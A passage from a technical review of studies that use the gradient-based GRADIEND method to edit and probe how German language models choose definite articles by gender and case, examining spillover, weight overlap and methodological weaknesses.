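| (1.8, 0.3, 0.4) | (−1.8, 0, 0) | 0.038 | 0 |
| (0, 0.3, 2.2) | (0, 0, −1.8) | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the language model uses the same weight to choose between *der* and *die* in the masculine nominative and the feminine genitive. The update then favours *die* nearly as strongly in the genitive sentence as in the intended cell. In the second row, the genitive depends on a different weight, so the update does not affect it. The training error is zero in both rows, so the loss does not penalise GRADIEND for learning the harmful update.

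The encoder's output of zero for the genitive sentence doesn't help, because the edited model uses the same new weights in all twelve cells.

For the same reason, a change in the feminine genitive doesn't mean that GRADIEND violated a constraint. Whether such a change occurs depends on the arrangement of the language model's weights. To study this arrangement, Drechsel and colleagues measure article probabilities in the other cells.

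### What the encoder distinguishes

Before editing any weights, Drechsel and colleagues tested their encoders on new sentences. They labeled the two directions of the trained swap 1 and −1 and the ten identity cells 0, and took the same number of examples from every cell. The table gives the correlations between these labels and h, again multiplied by 100.

| Model | Lowest of 19 swaps | Highest of 19 swaps | *der*/*die* in the nominative |
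|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 90.7 | 98.4 | 96.3 |
| GBERT | 95.3 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| ModernGBERT | 81.3 | 95.0 | 94.1 |
| EuroBERT | 50.6 | 72.9 | 61.9 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 51.0 | 71.1 | 56.6 |
| LLaMA | 50.5 | 67.0 | 59.2 |

The published correlations for the feminine and masculine nominative–dative swaps are identical to one decimal place in all six models. The two swaps use different article pairs, so one set of figures was probably copied from the other by mistake. The ranges above would change little, if at all, but there may be only 18 separate results.

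The three German BERT-style models clearly do better than the other three, but in all six the encoder gives opposite signs to the two directions of the trained swap. The lower correlations come largely from identity pairs that the encoder should map to zero but doesn't.

The opposite signs are weak evidence of grammatical knowledge. In the nominative *der*/*die* swap, the input for a masculine sentence is the gradient for *die*, and the input for a feminine sentence is the gradient for *der*. An encoder can separate them perfectly by detecting which article each gradient is for. If it did only that, giving 1 to every gradient for *die*, −1 to every gradient for *der* and 0 to all others, its values would match the labels for the trained cells but not for three identity cells: the feminine accusative, dative and genitive. Its correlation with the labels would be 64. For pairs of articles with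 two cells each, such as *das* and *die*, the same kind of encoder would score 71.

EuroBERT's results resemble those of this imaginary encoder. Its correlation for the nominative swap is 61.9, and identity pairs with *der* or *die* shift towards the sign of that article. Drechsel and colleagues suggest that a multilingual model distinguishes German articles less sharply, so even the gradients for correct articles carry information about the swap.

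Confidence may explain why GermanBERT and GBERT score so much higher. When a model is confident, its identity pairs have small gradients, which give values of h near zero. In the three-weight example, a model that is fairly sure of *der* has a slope of −0.1 in the first weight, which the encoder turns into −0.10. A less confident model might have a slope of −1.4, which becomes −0.89. An encoder that responds only to the word could score above 90 on a confident model and about 64 on an unconfident one, so the correlations do not show whether the German models' encoders respond to anything more than the word.

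In a more revealing test, Drechsel and colleagues gave the encoders inputs that weren't in the training data. They swapped the same two articles in other cells, for example by computing the gradient for *die* in a feminine dative sentence. The encoders for BERT-style models often gave these inputs the same sign as the trained swap, although the trained swap changes gender and the new one changes case. The gradients for *die* evidently have much in common across cells. We would expect some similarity even in a model that follows the rule, because it must produce *die* for every combination of gender and case that takes it. But the result shows that an encoder trained on one cell doesn't reliably distinguish it from others with the same article.

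In the two GPT-style models, the same inputs often gave values near zero, and the values for identity pairs with unrelated articles were spread over much of the range from −1 to 1. Drechsel and colleagues attribute both patterns to the small article classifier they had to add. They also tested gradients from the neutral news sentences, which contain no articles. The encoded values stayed close to zero in every model, so the encoders do not respond to just any gradient.

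Drechsel and Herbold later compared encoders across features and languages in multilingual BERT. They took all the networks trained on each category, aligned their signs and measured their response to examples from other categories. In some cases, English *he* and *she* lined up with German masculine and feminine articles. This could mean that the model's representations of social and grammatical gender partly overlap. The comparison did not control for chance similarities, and Drechsel and Herbold present the pattern as a hypothesis.

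### Comparison with a plain average

If W_d is essentially half the difference between two averages, a researcher might not need to train a network at all. In September 2026, Drechsel and Herbold published a comparison between learned encoder-decoders and a much simpler calculation,

d = (1/N) Σᵢ oᵢDᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the gradient difference for example i, N is the number of examples, and oᵢ is 1 or −1, so that all the differences favour the same category. With equally many examples from both categories, d is the same as the least-squares W_d above, apart from a possible change of sign. The calculation needs no training steps, random seeds or identity pairs.

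The study tested ten GPT-style models, with 70 million to 9 billion weights, on 15 tasks. The tasks ranged from choosing between *he* and *she* to retrieving a value from a short list. Two concerned the grammatical number and person of English pronouns, and none concerned German gender or case. The study applied both methods to weight gradients, activations, and activation gradients, which measure how the error would change if an activation changed.

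Drechsel and Herbold scored each method on two abilities, detection and intervention. Detection is how well the method's score separates new examples of a category from rival categories and neutral text. They used several measures of this and took the worst as the result. Intervention is how far an edit can raise or lower the probability of the intended word while the model keeps at least 99 percent of its general language-modelling score.

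Plain averages of activations were best at detection, and plain averages of weight gradients had the highest intervention scores overall. On tasks that contrast two categories, such as the article swaps, the plain average of weight gradients was not statistically distinguishable from GRADIEND or from the average of activation gradients. When the methods learned from examples of only one category, the plain average of weight gradients was clearly the strongest.

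The task closest to German agreement is choosing between singular pronouns, such as *I*, and plural ones, such as *they*. For the five models with detailed results, the table shows the detection score out of 100, then the intervention effect in percentage points of probability.

| Model | Average of activations | Average of weight gradients | GRADIEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 99.8 / 3.4 | 94.9 / 6.5 | 96.8 / 5.9 |
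| GPT-2 | 99.9 / 2.8 | 85.9 / 6.9 | 90.8 / 3.9 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 100.0 / 1.1 | 97.3 / 5.5 | 69.1 / 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100.0 / 2.0 | 96.3 / 4.5 | 96.3 / 11.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.3 / 4.3 | 98.6 / 5.8 | 57.2 / 0.7 |

The average of weight gradients moved pronoun probabilities by 4.5 to 6.9 points in all five models. GRADIEND's effect varied more, and was the largest in the table for Gemma and the smallest for Mistral. Tuning may explain some of this variation, because Drechsel and Herbold chose GRADIEND's learning rate for each model on the *he*/*she* task and reused it for all the other tasks, whereas averaging has no learning rate.

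They also compared the learned directions with the averages for a subset of models and tasks. The two were generally far more similar than random directions would be, though less so for weight gradients than for activations. Training therefore tends towards the average without quite reaching it. For weight gradients, learned directions closer to the average tended to perform better at both detection and intervention.

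The comparison doesn't show how well a plain average would work on German articles, because it includes no BERT-style models and its version of GRADIEND used neutral text for identity pairs, whereas the article study used the ten other cells. It does suggest an easy control that the article study lacks, which is to test plain averages for the 19 swaps. If these changed the same cells as the learned updates, the identity pairs would have contributed little to keeping those updates specific.

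Drechsel and Herbold also tested how much it helps to restrict a method to one layer. For the plain average of weight gradients, they chose the layer that detected a feature best on validation data. On new data, that layer detected the feature better than all layers together in 84 percent of comparisons, with an average gain of 14 points out of 100. For intervention, the same layer did better than all layers together in only 57 percent of comparisons, and the gain was about one point. A layer where a feature is easy to detect is therefore not necessarily the best place to change it. They did not try single layers with GRADIEND because each would have required training another network.

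## Editing the weights and measuring which articles change

Drechsel and colleagues add an update to the language model's weights and test the edited model on sentences from all twelve cells to find out which articles the update affects. If an edit trained on one use of *der* also changes another, the two uses must depend on some of the same weights.

### Choosing the strength of an edit

The edit adds α·dec(h*) to the weights, with h* fixed at 1 or −1, so the step size α sets its strength. An edit with too small an α has no measurable effect, while too large an α breaks the model, changing its predictions for articles along with everything else. When Drechsel and colleagues raised α for one GermanBERT edit, the probability of *die* rose up to a point, while the model became worse at predicting words in general.

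They therefore try a series of values of α and test each edited model on the neutral news sentences. For BERT-style models, the score is the share of hidden words that the model predicts correctly, and a value of α passes if the edited model keeps at least 99 percent of the original score. From the values that pass, they choose the one that gives the new article the highest average probability in the trained cell. By default, Drechsel and Herbold's Python package takes the largest α that passes, which is the same value as long as larger steps have larger effects. In their original study of social bias, Drechsel and Herbold varied both h and α, testing 15 values of h with 16 of α.

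For GPT-style models, the score is perplexity, the exponential of the average error per word, which may rise by about 1 percent. This limit is probably stricter than the accuracy limit for BERT-style models, because perplexity responds to every change in the probability of the correct word. A BERT-style model could assign a lower probability to every correct word without losing any accuracy, as long as its top-ranked words stayed the same.

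The chosen values of α range from 0.001 to 1 and are not comparable between edits, because the vectors they multiply differ in length. The size of an effect also depends on where an edit reached the 99 percent limit. Two of ModernGBERT's edits towards *die*, both with an α of 0.2, raised the probability of *die* in their trained cells by 10.67 and 13.73 percentage points. A third, with an α of 0.001, raised it by less than 0.01 points. The third result is little evidence about ModernGBERT's grammar, since the edit barely changed the model.

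### Three predictions for one edit

Drechsel and colleagues compare the results with three patterns. The table shows what each predicts for the nominative edit from *der* to *die*, which replaces a masculine article with a feminine one.

| Pattern | Masculine nominative (trained) | Other masculine cells | Feminine dative and genitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rule | *die* replaces *der* | no change | no change |
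| General gender rule | *die* replaces *der* | accusative: *die* replaces *den*; dative: *der* replaces *dem*; genitive: *der* replaces *des* | *der* becomes more likely |
| Spillover | *die* replaces *der* | no change | *die* replaces *der* |

"Replaces" here means only that one article gains probability at the other's expense. If the edit acts on a general gender rule, it would shift the model from masculine to feminine in every case. Drechsel and colleagues expect the same shift in feminine sentences, where the feminine article is already correct and should become even more likely. If the effect is spillover, the edit would affect the word *der* wherever it is correct, whatever the gender and case.

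The feminine dative and genitive are the most informative cells because all three patterns differ there. In *Die Kinder gaben der Lehrerin die Zeichnung* ("The children gave the teacher the drawing"), the probability of *der* before *Lehrerin* should stay the same under a local rule, rise under a general gender rule and fall under spillover.

### Changes in the three cells of *der*

For each cell, Drechsel and colleagues average an article's probability over the test sentences with a single gap, then subtract the original model's average from the edited model's. They also report Cohen's d, which divides this change by the standard deviation of the probabilities across sentences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

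The detailed results cover seven edits that replace *der* with another article. The table gives the rise in the new article's probability in GermanBERT, in percentage points, with Cohen's d in brackets. Bold marks the trained cell.

| Trained swap | New article | Masculine nominative | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine–feminine, nominative | die | **0.04 (0.30)** | 0.01 (0.16) | 0.00 (0.12) | 0.05 (0.01) |
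| Feminine, accusative–dative | die | 0.05 (0.25) | **0.33 (0.24)** | 0.04 (0.16) | 0.09 (0.02) |
| Feminine, accusative–genitive | die | 0.66 (0.32) | 1.40 (0.37) | **1.85 (0.47)** | 0.18 (0.03) |
| Masculine, nominative–dative | dem | **0.04 (0.16)** | 0.02 (0.13) | 0.00 (0.08) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| Feminine–neuter, dative | dem | 0.00 (0.11) | **0.01 (0.17)** | 0.00 (0.08) | 0.03 (0.02) |
| Masculine, nominative–genitive | des | **0.14 (0.15)** | 0.02 (0.04) | 0.28 (0.35) | 0.01 (0.01) |
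| Feminine–neuter, genitive | des | 0.25 (0.12) | 0.08 (0.07) | **3.70 (0.55)** | 0.07 (0.05) |

The feminine accusative–genitive edit is the clearest case of spillover. It was trained to favor *die* over *der* in feminine genitive sentences, where it raised the probability of *die* by 1.85 points. The probability also rose by 1.40 points in the feminine dative and by 0.66 in the masculine nominative, which uses the same article as the feminine genitive, *der*, but differs in gender and case.

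Other edits had much less effect outside their target cell. The feminine–neuter genitive edit has the same trained cell and the same α of 0.5, but its new article is *des*. It raised the probability of *des* by 3.70 points in the feminine genitive, by 0.25 in the masculine nominative and by 0.08 in the feminine dative. How far an edit spreads evidently depends on both the new article and the one it replaces.

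The next table compares all six models on the nominative edit from *der* to *die*, in order of size.

| Model | Weights | Masculine nominative (trained) | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 109 million | 0.04 (0.30) | 0.01 (0.16) | 0.00 (0.12) | 0.05 (0.01) |
| GermanGPT-2 | 124 million | 0.31 (0.08) | 0.25 (0.08) | 0.15 (0.05) | 0.00 (−0.03) |
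| EuroBERT | 212 million | 7.36 (0.60) | 0.48 (0.21) | 0.25 (0.11) | 0.01 (0.01) |
| GBERT | 336 million | 0.13 (0.27) | 0.02 (0.14) | 0.01 (0.11) | −0.02 (0.00) |
| ModernGBERT | 1.06 billion | 10.67 (0.69) | 7.28 (0.52) | 3.09 (0.38) | 1.26 (0.14) |
| LLaMA | 3.21 billion | 0.03 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.00 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.12) |

EuroBERT and ModernGBERT changed by similar amounts in the trained cell but differed greatly elsewhere. In EuroBERT, the trained cell changed about 15 times as much as the feminine dative and 29 times as much as the feminine genitive, close to the local pattern. In ModernGBERT, the feminine dative changed about two-thirds as much as the trained cell. The probability of *die* also rose by 1.26 points on neutral text, which suggests the edit made *die* more likely almost everywhere. This general rise probably contributed to the spillover, although the change in the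 feminine dative was nearly six times as large.

EuroBERT's result is surprising because its encoder had scored far lower on this swap than the other BERT-style models' encoders. But the encoder plays no part in the edit, so its score is a poor guide to how local the edit will be. EuroBERT's edits were also not consistently local. Its feminine accusative–genitive edit raised *die* by 0.12 points in the genitive cell it was trained on, by the same amount in the masculine nominative, and by 0.21 in the feminine dative.

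### Heatmaps of all twelve cells

Drechsel and colleagues also plotted how the nominative edit changed each of the six articles in each of the twelve cells, for 72 combinations per model. In GermanBERT, about 55 of these changes were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If an edit affected only the cell it was trained on, as the local pattern requires, nearly all 72 changes should have been zero.

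The general gender rule matched part of the grid. It failed most clearly in the feminine dative and genitive, where it predicted that *der* would become more likely, but *der* became less likely in most models. Spillover predicts this drop, and most of its other predictions were also in the right direction.

Cells with the same article and the same case also tended to change together, even when the edit involved neither that article nor that case. For example, the edit from *die* to *der* raised the probability of *des* in the masculine genitive, as a general gender rule would predict, but also in the neuter genitive. Drechsel and colleagues call this transitive spillover. Part of it may come from mislabelled sentences, since the labelling program often confused the masculine and neuter genitives.

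The heatmap colours are hard to compare between models because each model has its own scale. The scale runs to 0.1 percentage points in either direction for GermanBERT and LLaMA, and to 20 points for ModernGBERT, so the same shade can represent a change 200 times larger in ModernGBERT than in the other two.

In their discussion of the heatmaps, Drechsel and colleagues write that LLaMA is the only model without an "increase" in the probability of *der* in the feminine dative and genitive. The word should almost certainly be "decrease", because they have just described the changes there as contradicting the gender rule and agreeing with spillover, and an edit from *der* to *die* that spills over must lower the probability of *der*. The sentence is the same in the preprint and the conference version.

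Even with this correction, LLaMA shows some spillover. Its probability of *die* rose significantly in the feminine dative, by 0.02 points, and in the feminine genitive, by less than 0.01. If *der* did not lose probability in these cases, the increase must have come from the other articles.

Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the changes reflect a mixture of "structured generalization and surface-article-linked effects". They find that the spillover is restricted but that the changes do not fully follow rules. They take this as evidence that the models choose articles at least partly from memorised associations, not purely by rule.

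### Signs of general damage

An edit that damages a model can change its articles for reasons unrelated to grammar. Drechsel and colleagues argue that this didn't happen, because changes on neutral text were mostly not significant, but that is true of only three of the six models. Of the 42 edits, 26 significantly changed the new article's probability on neutral text, although most of these changes were tiny. The effect was significant for two of the seven edits in each of GermanBERT and GBERT, three in EuroBERT, six in each of ModernGBERT and GermanGPT-2, and all seven in LLaMA.

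As a second check, Drechsel and colleagues ran the edited models on SuperGLEBer, a German benchmark of 29 language tasks. The scores have a margin of error of ±0.4 points.

| Model | Original score | Scores after the seven edits |
|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 70.7 | 70.1–70.2 |
| GBERT | 76.7 | 76.6–76.8 |
| EuroBERT | 68.3 | 67.0–68.4 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 45.4 | 45.3 |

Most scores stayed within the margin of error. GermanBERT lost about half a point after every edit, whether α was 0.01 or 0.5. A loss caused by the edits would normally grow with their strength, so this one may have another cause. EuroBERT lost between 0.8 and 1.3 points after four of its seven edits, and the nominative edit was not among them.

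The benchmark is weaker evidence than the number of tasks suggests, because a task on which the original model already scores zero can't show any damage from editing. For some combinations of model and task, the part of the program that looks for names found none and scored zero. Drechsel and colleagues blame incompatible software, since the original models had the same problem.

They also left out ModernGBERT and LLaMA because of the compute required. The check would have been most useful for ModernGBERT, because edits to it had the largest effects on both articles and neutral text. One edit raised the probability of *dem* in the feminine dative by 27.06 points.

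### How much the changes reveal about grammar

Statistical significance does little to separate the three patterns, because 125 of the 126 changes across six models, seven edits and three cells of *der* were significant. The one exception was in a trained cell, where LLaMA's masculine nominative–genitive edit did not significantly raise the probability of *des* in the masculine nominative, though it did in both feminine cells. The test sets contain roughly 1,600 to 6,100 sentences each, enough to detect a tiny but consistent change. The update also alters practically every weight in the model, so it would be surprising if any probability stayed exactly the same. It is more useful to compare the size of the change in the trained cell with the size elsewhere.

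Cohen's d complicates that comparison because it divides the change in probability by the standard deviation. In GermanBERT, the nominative edit raised the probability of *die* by 0.04 points in the trained cell and by 0.05 on neutral text, but the values of d are 0.30 and 0.01. GermanBERT assigns *die* almost no probability in masculine nominative sentences, so the standard deviation there is only about 0.13 points, compared with several points on neutral text. Drechsel and colleagues find that the other cells of *der* changed much more than neutral text, which is true of d but not always of the probabilities themselves.

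Changes in percentage points are hard to compare, because an equally strong edit moves a probability less when it starts close to zero. An edit that multiplies the odds of an article by 1.65 raises its probability from 1 to 1.6 percent, or from 20 to 29 percent. The published tables give the changes but not the starting probabilities, so a large change in a cell may mean only that the model was less certain before the edit.

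This may explain why the masculine nominative–genitive edit, which was trained to favour *des* over *der* in masculine nominative sentences, raised *des* more in the feminine genitive in five of the six models. In ModernGBERT, for example, *des* gained 2.62 points in the feminine genitive and 0.57 in the masculine nominative. *Des* is a genitive article, so a model probably assigns it a higher probability in a feminine genitive sentence, even though it is wrong there, than in a nominative one. Reporting the change in log-odds for each cell would largely remove this problem.

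Drechsel and colleagues respond to the objection that the effects are small by saying they kept them small on purpose. Their 99 percent limit holds most changes below one percentage point, and they suggest that a looser limit might reveal more generalisation. This is a fair defence of the method, since strong edits could damage the models more generally, but it leaves open whether the changes matter for the models' behaviour. A rise of 0.04 points in the average probability of *die* will hardly ever make GermanBERT choose it over *der*.

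They also acknowledge that each edit follows only one direction, which may miss a rule that the model implements in a more distributed or context-dependent way. This limits the conclusion more than the small effects do. The experiment shows that one update, learned without any penalty for side effects on other cells, changes several of them, but a different update might not. A researcher could search directly for an update that favours *die* in the masculine nominative and leaves *der* alone in the feminine dative and genitive. If such an update worked on new nouns, it would show that the model can treat the cells separately, despite the spillover from the GRADIEND edit.

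The study does not include another useful control, a random update of the same length, similar to the random directions that Lasri and colleagues removed from BERT's activations. This control would show how much the article probabilities change when an update to the weights doesn't target any article.

The results count against the strictest version of the rule-encoding hypothesis, in which each cell has separate weights. They are weaker evidence against a model that determines gender and case by rule and then uses shared weights to produce the word *der*, because such a model could also show spillover.

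In discussing the limits of their study, Drechsel and colleagues argue that if models do not learn strict rules for a system as small and regular as the German articles, they must memorise more complex systems as well. This does not follow, because there are only six German articles, all very common words, and a model can memorise them easily. A rule would be more useful for a system with thousands of forms.

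### Whether larger models show less spillover

Drechsel and colleagues see a tentative trend towards less spillover in larger models, based on LLaMA, the largest of the six. They suggest that larger models may rely less on memorisation.

Their own figures show no decline in spillover with model size. ModernGBERT is the second-largest model and the largest BERT-style one, but in the nominative edit it had by far the most spillover in percentage points. The change in the feminine dative, as a percentage of the change in the trained cell, was about 7 percent in EuroBERT, 15 percent in GBERT, 68 percent in ModernGBERT and 81 percent in GermanGPT-2. The rounded figures give 67 percent for LLaMA and 25 percent for GermanBERT, the smallest model, but GermanBERT's changes are so small that rounding could shift its percentage considerably.

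LLaMA's three edits from *der* to *die* also had almost the same effects, although each had a different trained cell.

| Trained cell | Masculine nominative | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nominative | 0.03 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.00 (0.04) |
| Feminine dative | 0.03 (0.10) | 0.03 (0.07) | 0.00 (0.04) |
| Feminine genitive | 0.04 (0.10) | 0.03 (0.07) | 0.00 (0.04) |

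The edit for the feminine genitive had its smallest effect on the feminine genitive itself. The largest change was in the masculine nominative, regardless of which cell the edit was trained on. If LLaMA kept the three uses of *der* more separate than smaller models do, the largest change should be in the trained cell. The pattern looks more like a single update that exchanges the two words.

The added article classifier may cause some of this, because it lies between LLaMA's weights and the article probabilities. It is another reason not to attribute LLaMA's results to its size. Drechsel and colleagues caution that their experiments cannot establish a scaling trend. A fair test would compare several sizes of one model trained on the same German text.

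## Comparing the weights that different updates change most

Drechsel and colleagues compared the weights that each update changes most, because article probabilities show how far an edit's effects spread but not whether two edits change the same weights. If the updates for two swaps change mostly the same weights, the model probably doesn't have a separate mechanism for each.

### Counting shared weights

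Drechsel and colleagues rank a language model's weights by the absolute size of their entries in the decoder vector W_d and keep the top 1,000. If A and B are the lists for two updates, their top-k overlap is

|A ∩ B| / k, with k = 1,000.

Two updates that share 734 of their top 1,000 weights have an overlap of 73.4 percent.

Almost any overlap between two lists is more than we would expect by chance. GermanBERT has 109.1 million weights, so two random lists of 1,000 weights would share 1,000²/109,100,000 ≈ 0.009 weights on average, and only about one such pair in 109 would share any.

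The measure ignores the sign of each change. Two updates could have identical lists and still push every weight on them in opposite directions.

### Overlap between updates for the same two articles

Drechsel and colleagues grouped the updates by the pair of articles they exchange and reported the highest overlap between any two updates in each group. The table gives these figures for six article pairs and a control group.

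| Articles | Updates in group | GermanBERT | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *der* / *die* | 5 | 73.4% | 84.0% |
| *der* / *des* | 3 | 92.1% | 89.9% |
| *der* / *dem* | 3 | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| *das* / *die* | 2 | 63.5% | 75.6% |
| *das* / *dem* | 2 | 56.3% | 76.0% |
| *das* / *des* | 2 | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| Control | 4 | 27.4% | 38.9% |

(In their own table, Drechsel and colleagues give the figures for *der*/*des* and *der*/*dem* the other way round. The counts in their Venn diagrams match the order above.)

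The means for the six article groups are between 75 and 90 percent, roughly twice the control figure. Drechsel and colleagues infer that swaps of the same two articles rely on a shared set of weights rather than a separate mechanism for each combination of gender and case.

### What the control updates have in common

The control group links four cells that all have different articles: *die* (feminine accusative), *der* (feminine dative), *das* (neuter accusative) and *dem* (neuter dative). Its four updates exchange *die*/*der*, *das*/*dem*, *das*/*die* and *dem*/*der*.

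Although the cells have different articles, four of the six possible pairs of updates share an article and a cell. For example, *das*/*dem* and *das*/*die* both include *das* in the neuter accusative. The other two pairs share no article. In all six models, the published control figure comes from a pair that shares an article. If the control group had included only the two pairs that share no article, its mean would have been 32.5 percent instead of 38.9, which slightly strengthens the case for word-specific overlap.

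Even these two pairs overlap far more than expected by chance. In GermanBERT they share 192 and 242 weights, more than 20,000 times the expected number. One possible reason is that some weights have large gradients for almost any prediction. For instance, the weights of layer normalisation rescale a whole activation dimension at every position in the sentence, so a small change to one of them has a large effect. If so, random lists are too weak a baseline, and updates for unrelated words would be a better comparison.

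Grammar is another possible reason, because the two pairs of updates without a common article each share a grammatical change. *Die*/*der* and *das*/*dem* both switch between accusative and dative, while *das*/*die* and *dem*/*der* both switch between neuter and feminine. A model with a general component for case should use it for both *die*/*der* and *das*/*dem*, whatever the gender of the noun.

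The diagrams show little sign of a large component of this kind. In GermanBERT, the two updates for case overlap by 24 percent and the two for gender by 19 percent, compared with 26 to 27 percent for pairs that share an article and a cell but change different features. The other models show similarly small differences on average. Sharing a grammatical change thus seems to matter no more than sharing one article and one cell, and either matters much less than sharing both articles. Every pair in the control group shares words, a grammatical change, or both, so we can't tell from it how much of the 19 to 24 percent is due to grammar.

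### The pairs behind the highest figures

The highest overlap in a group can overstate how much its pairs typically overlap. It is also likely to be higher in groups with more pairs, and the *der*/*die* group has ten pairs, from five updates, while *das*/*dem* has only one. The overlaps of the other pairs can be calculated from the counts in the Venn diagrams.

| Model | *der*/*die*, lowest pair | *der*/*die*, average | *der*/*die*, highest pair | Control, average |
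|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 36% | 56% | 73% | 25% |
| GBERT | 17% | 39% | 77% | 25% |
| ModernGBERT | 55% | 73% | 87% | 24% |
| EuroBERT | 61% | 71% | 84% | 49% |
| GermanGPT-2 | 70% | 81% | 91% | 32% |
| LLaMA | 86% | 89% | 92% | 38% |

In every model, *der*/*die* updates still overlap more on average than control updates, with overall averages of 68 percent and 32 percent. But the result is much weaker for GBERT than its published figure of 77 percent suggests. One of its five *der*/*die* updates shares only 17 to 25 percent of its top weights with each of the other four, about the same as an average control pair.

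Many of the high figures also come from updates that share some training data. The two most similar *der*/*die* updates in GermanBERT are the feminine nominative–genitive and accusative–genitive swaps. Both use the same feminine genitive sentences, with *die* as the alternative to *der*, so half of their training data is the same by design.

The 92 percent for *der*/*des* has a similar explanation. This is the overlap between the feminine–masculine and feminine–neuter swaps in the genitive, which share the feminine sentences and differ only in whether the sentences with *des* are masculine or neuter. The labelling program often confused these two genders. Each swap shares only about 49 percent of its top weights with the masculine nominative–genitive swap, which exchanges the same two articles but changes case rather than gender.

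A cleaner comparison uses updates that share only the two articles. The nominative gender swap between *der* and *die* shares no cell with the feminine accusative–dative and accusative–genitive swaps, and in GermanBERT it overlaps with them by 36 and 38 percent. It overlaps by 46 and 48 percent with the two case swaps that also use feminine nominative sentences. The four case swaps overlap with one another by 55 to 73 percent.

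GermanBERT's most affected weights therefore depend on more than the two articles. The case updates resemble each other more than they resemble the gender update. Some separation between gender and case would produce this pattern, but so could the nouns, because the case swaps involve only feminine nouns and the gender swap also involves masculine ones. In the other models, updates that share only the two articles overlap by between 35 percent in GBERT and almost 88 percent in LLaMA.

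High overlap does not reliably predict spillover either. EuroBERT and ModernGBERT have nearly the same average overlap for *der*/*die*, at 71 and 73 percent, but the nominative edit spilled over far more in ModernGBERT. The lists contain only the weights that an update changes most, while the effect on a sentence also depends on the signs of the changes and on millions of smaller changes.

LLaMA is more consistent, with five *der*/*die* updates that are nearly the same. This fits the nearly identical effects of its edits from *der* to *die*, but is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that larger models rely less on memorised words. If high overlap were a sign of memorisation, LLaMA would show the most memorisation of the six models, though its added article classifier again makes the comparison uncertain.

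### List length, training runs and rounding

The overlap depends on k, the number of weights in each list. Drechsel and colleagues calculated it for a wide range of list lengths and found a similar pattern in many cases. Overlap is fairly high and stable for short lists, often falls as the lists include weights that rank less consistently, and rises again towards 100 percent as the lists approach the size of the whole model. The researchers chose a k of 1,000 because it lies in the stable range for most models and groups.

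They therefore chose k after looking at the overlaps, and in a range where overlap tends to be high. The article groups overlap more than the control group at every k up to 10,000, however, so the contrast doesn't depend on the exact choice. But even 10,000 weights are less than 0.01 percent of GermanBERT. They do not report how much of an edit's effect comes from its top 1,000 weights. Applying only those changes would test this directly.

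Each list comes from the best of three training runs. The study doesn't report the overlap between two runs of the same swap, so the 75 percent overlap between different swaps is hard to interpret. It could reflect a real difference between swaps if two runs of the same swap shared 95 percent of their top weights, but if they also shared only 75 percent, this measure couldn't distinguish the swaps.

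Rounding may add to the overlap in LLaMA and ModernGBERT, because Drechsel and colleagues trained the networks for these models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Many weights near the cut-off could then be tied for a place on the list. If the program breaks ties by position in the model, the lists for different updates will tend to include the same tied weights. Overlap is also high for GermanGPT-2 and EuroBERT, which used a more precise format, so rounding is not needed to produce high overlap.

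### Whether the entries for *der* and *die* cause the overlap

BERT-style models usually use the same table of word vectors to read input words and to score candidate output words. If GRADIEND can change this table, the entries for *der* and *die* alone might produce overlap.

The score of a word at the gap is, apart from a constant, the product of its entry e and the final vector v that the model computes there. The quantity the update should increase is

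log(*p*(die)/*p*(der)) = score(die) − score(der).

As far as scoring is concerned, its gradient is v for the entry of *die*, −v for the entry of *der* and zero for every other entry. In GermanBERT, the two entries contain 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, enough to fill a list of 1,000. If v tends to have its largest values in the same positions at every article gap, the same weights will rank high in every *der*/*die* swap, even in a model that works out gender and case perfectly by rule.

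The word vectors are very probably among the weights in the article study, though it describes those weights only as "selected model parameters". Drechsel and Herbold included the word vectors in their original study, and aieng-lab's *Training Arguments*, a guide to the GRADIEND software, describes the same default, which covers every weight except those of the prediction head.

None of these sources tests whether the shared table causes the overlap, but the control group allows a rough check. If the entries for the two articles filled most of each list, updates with one article in common would share up to half of their weights, and updates with none in common would share almost no weights. In GermanBERT, the average overlap is 27 percent for updates with one article in common and 22 percent for those with none. In GBERT, it is about 25 percent for both groups. Individual word entries therefore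 probably account for only a small part of the overlap in these models.

The GPT-style models support the same conclusion. They have the highest overlaps for *der*/*die*, even though the added classifier scores the articles without using the language model's own table.

The two words can also affect the lists indirectly. The gradient computation works backwards from the scores, starting with the difference between the entries for *die* and *der*, which is the same in every cell. Weights that feed into the dimensions where the two entries differ most will therefore tend to have large gradients in every *der*/*die* swap, wherever they are in the model. The classifier in a GPT-style model can have the same effect, because it has its own numbers for each article. This indirect effect would also explain why sharing both articles matters so much more than sharing one, but nobody has tested that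 explanation.

Neither the article study nor the later study of the software breaks down the top 1,000 weights by layer, so readers cannot tell how many belong to word vectors, attention or feed-forward blocks, or whether they lie in early or late layers. Researchers could easily check part of this, because the software lets users train on chosen layers only, and aieng-lab gives a setting that selects all the encoder layers and leaves out the word vectors. If the overlaps stayed high with this setting, the entries for *der* and *die* could not be their direct cause. The indirect effect would remain, because the gradient would still start at the scoring step.

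### Forty-five updates in multilingual BERT

In their 2026 study of the GRADIEND software, Drechsel and Herbold compared updates for a much wider range of features, all in multilingual BERT. They trained 45 updates, each on a pair of categories. Besides the German articles, the categories cover English *he* and *she*, race, religion, English pronouns of different person and number, and positive and negative adjectives. They averaged the results over three successful training runs instead of choosing the best one, so these comparisons depend less on a single run.

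As in the article study, the top-1,000 weights overlap more between German swaps that exchange the same articles than between other German swaps. Overlap between different families of features is generally smaller, although it is comparatively large between race and religion. Unlike the article study, this wider comparison includes updates unrelated to German articles. Since overlap is lower across families, weights that matter for every prediction cannot explain all of the overlap among German swaps. Drechsel and Herbold present the results as a heatmap and do not separate updates that share a cell from those that share only the articles.

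Their comparison of encoders, which in some cases linked English *he* and *she* with German masculine and feminine, uses what they call a cross-encoding matrix. Its entry for categories i and j is

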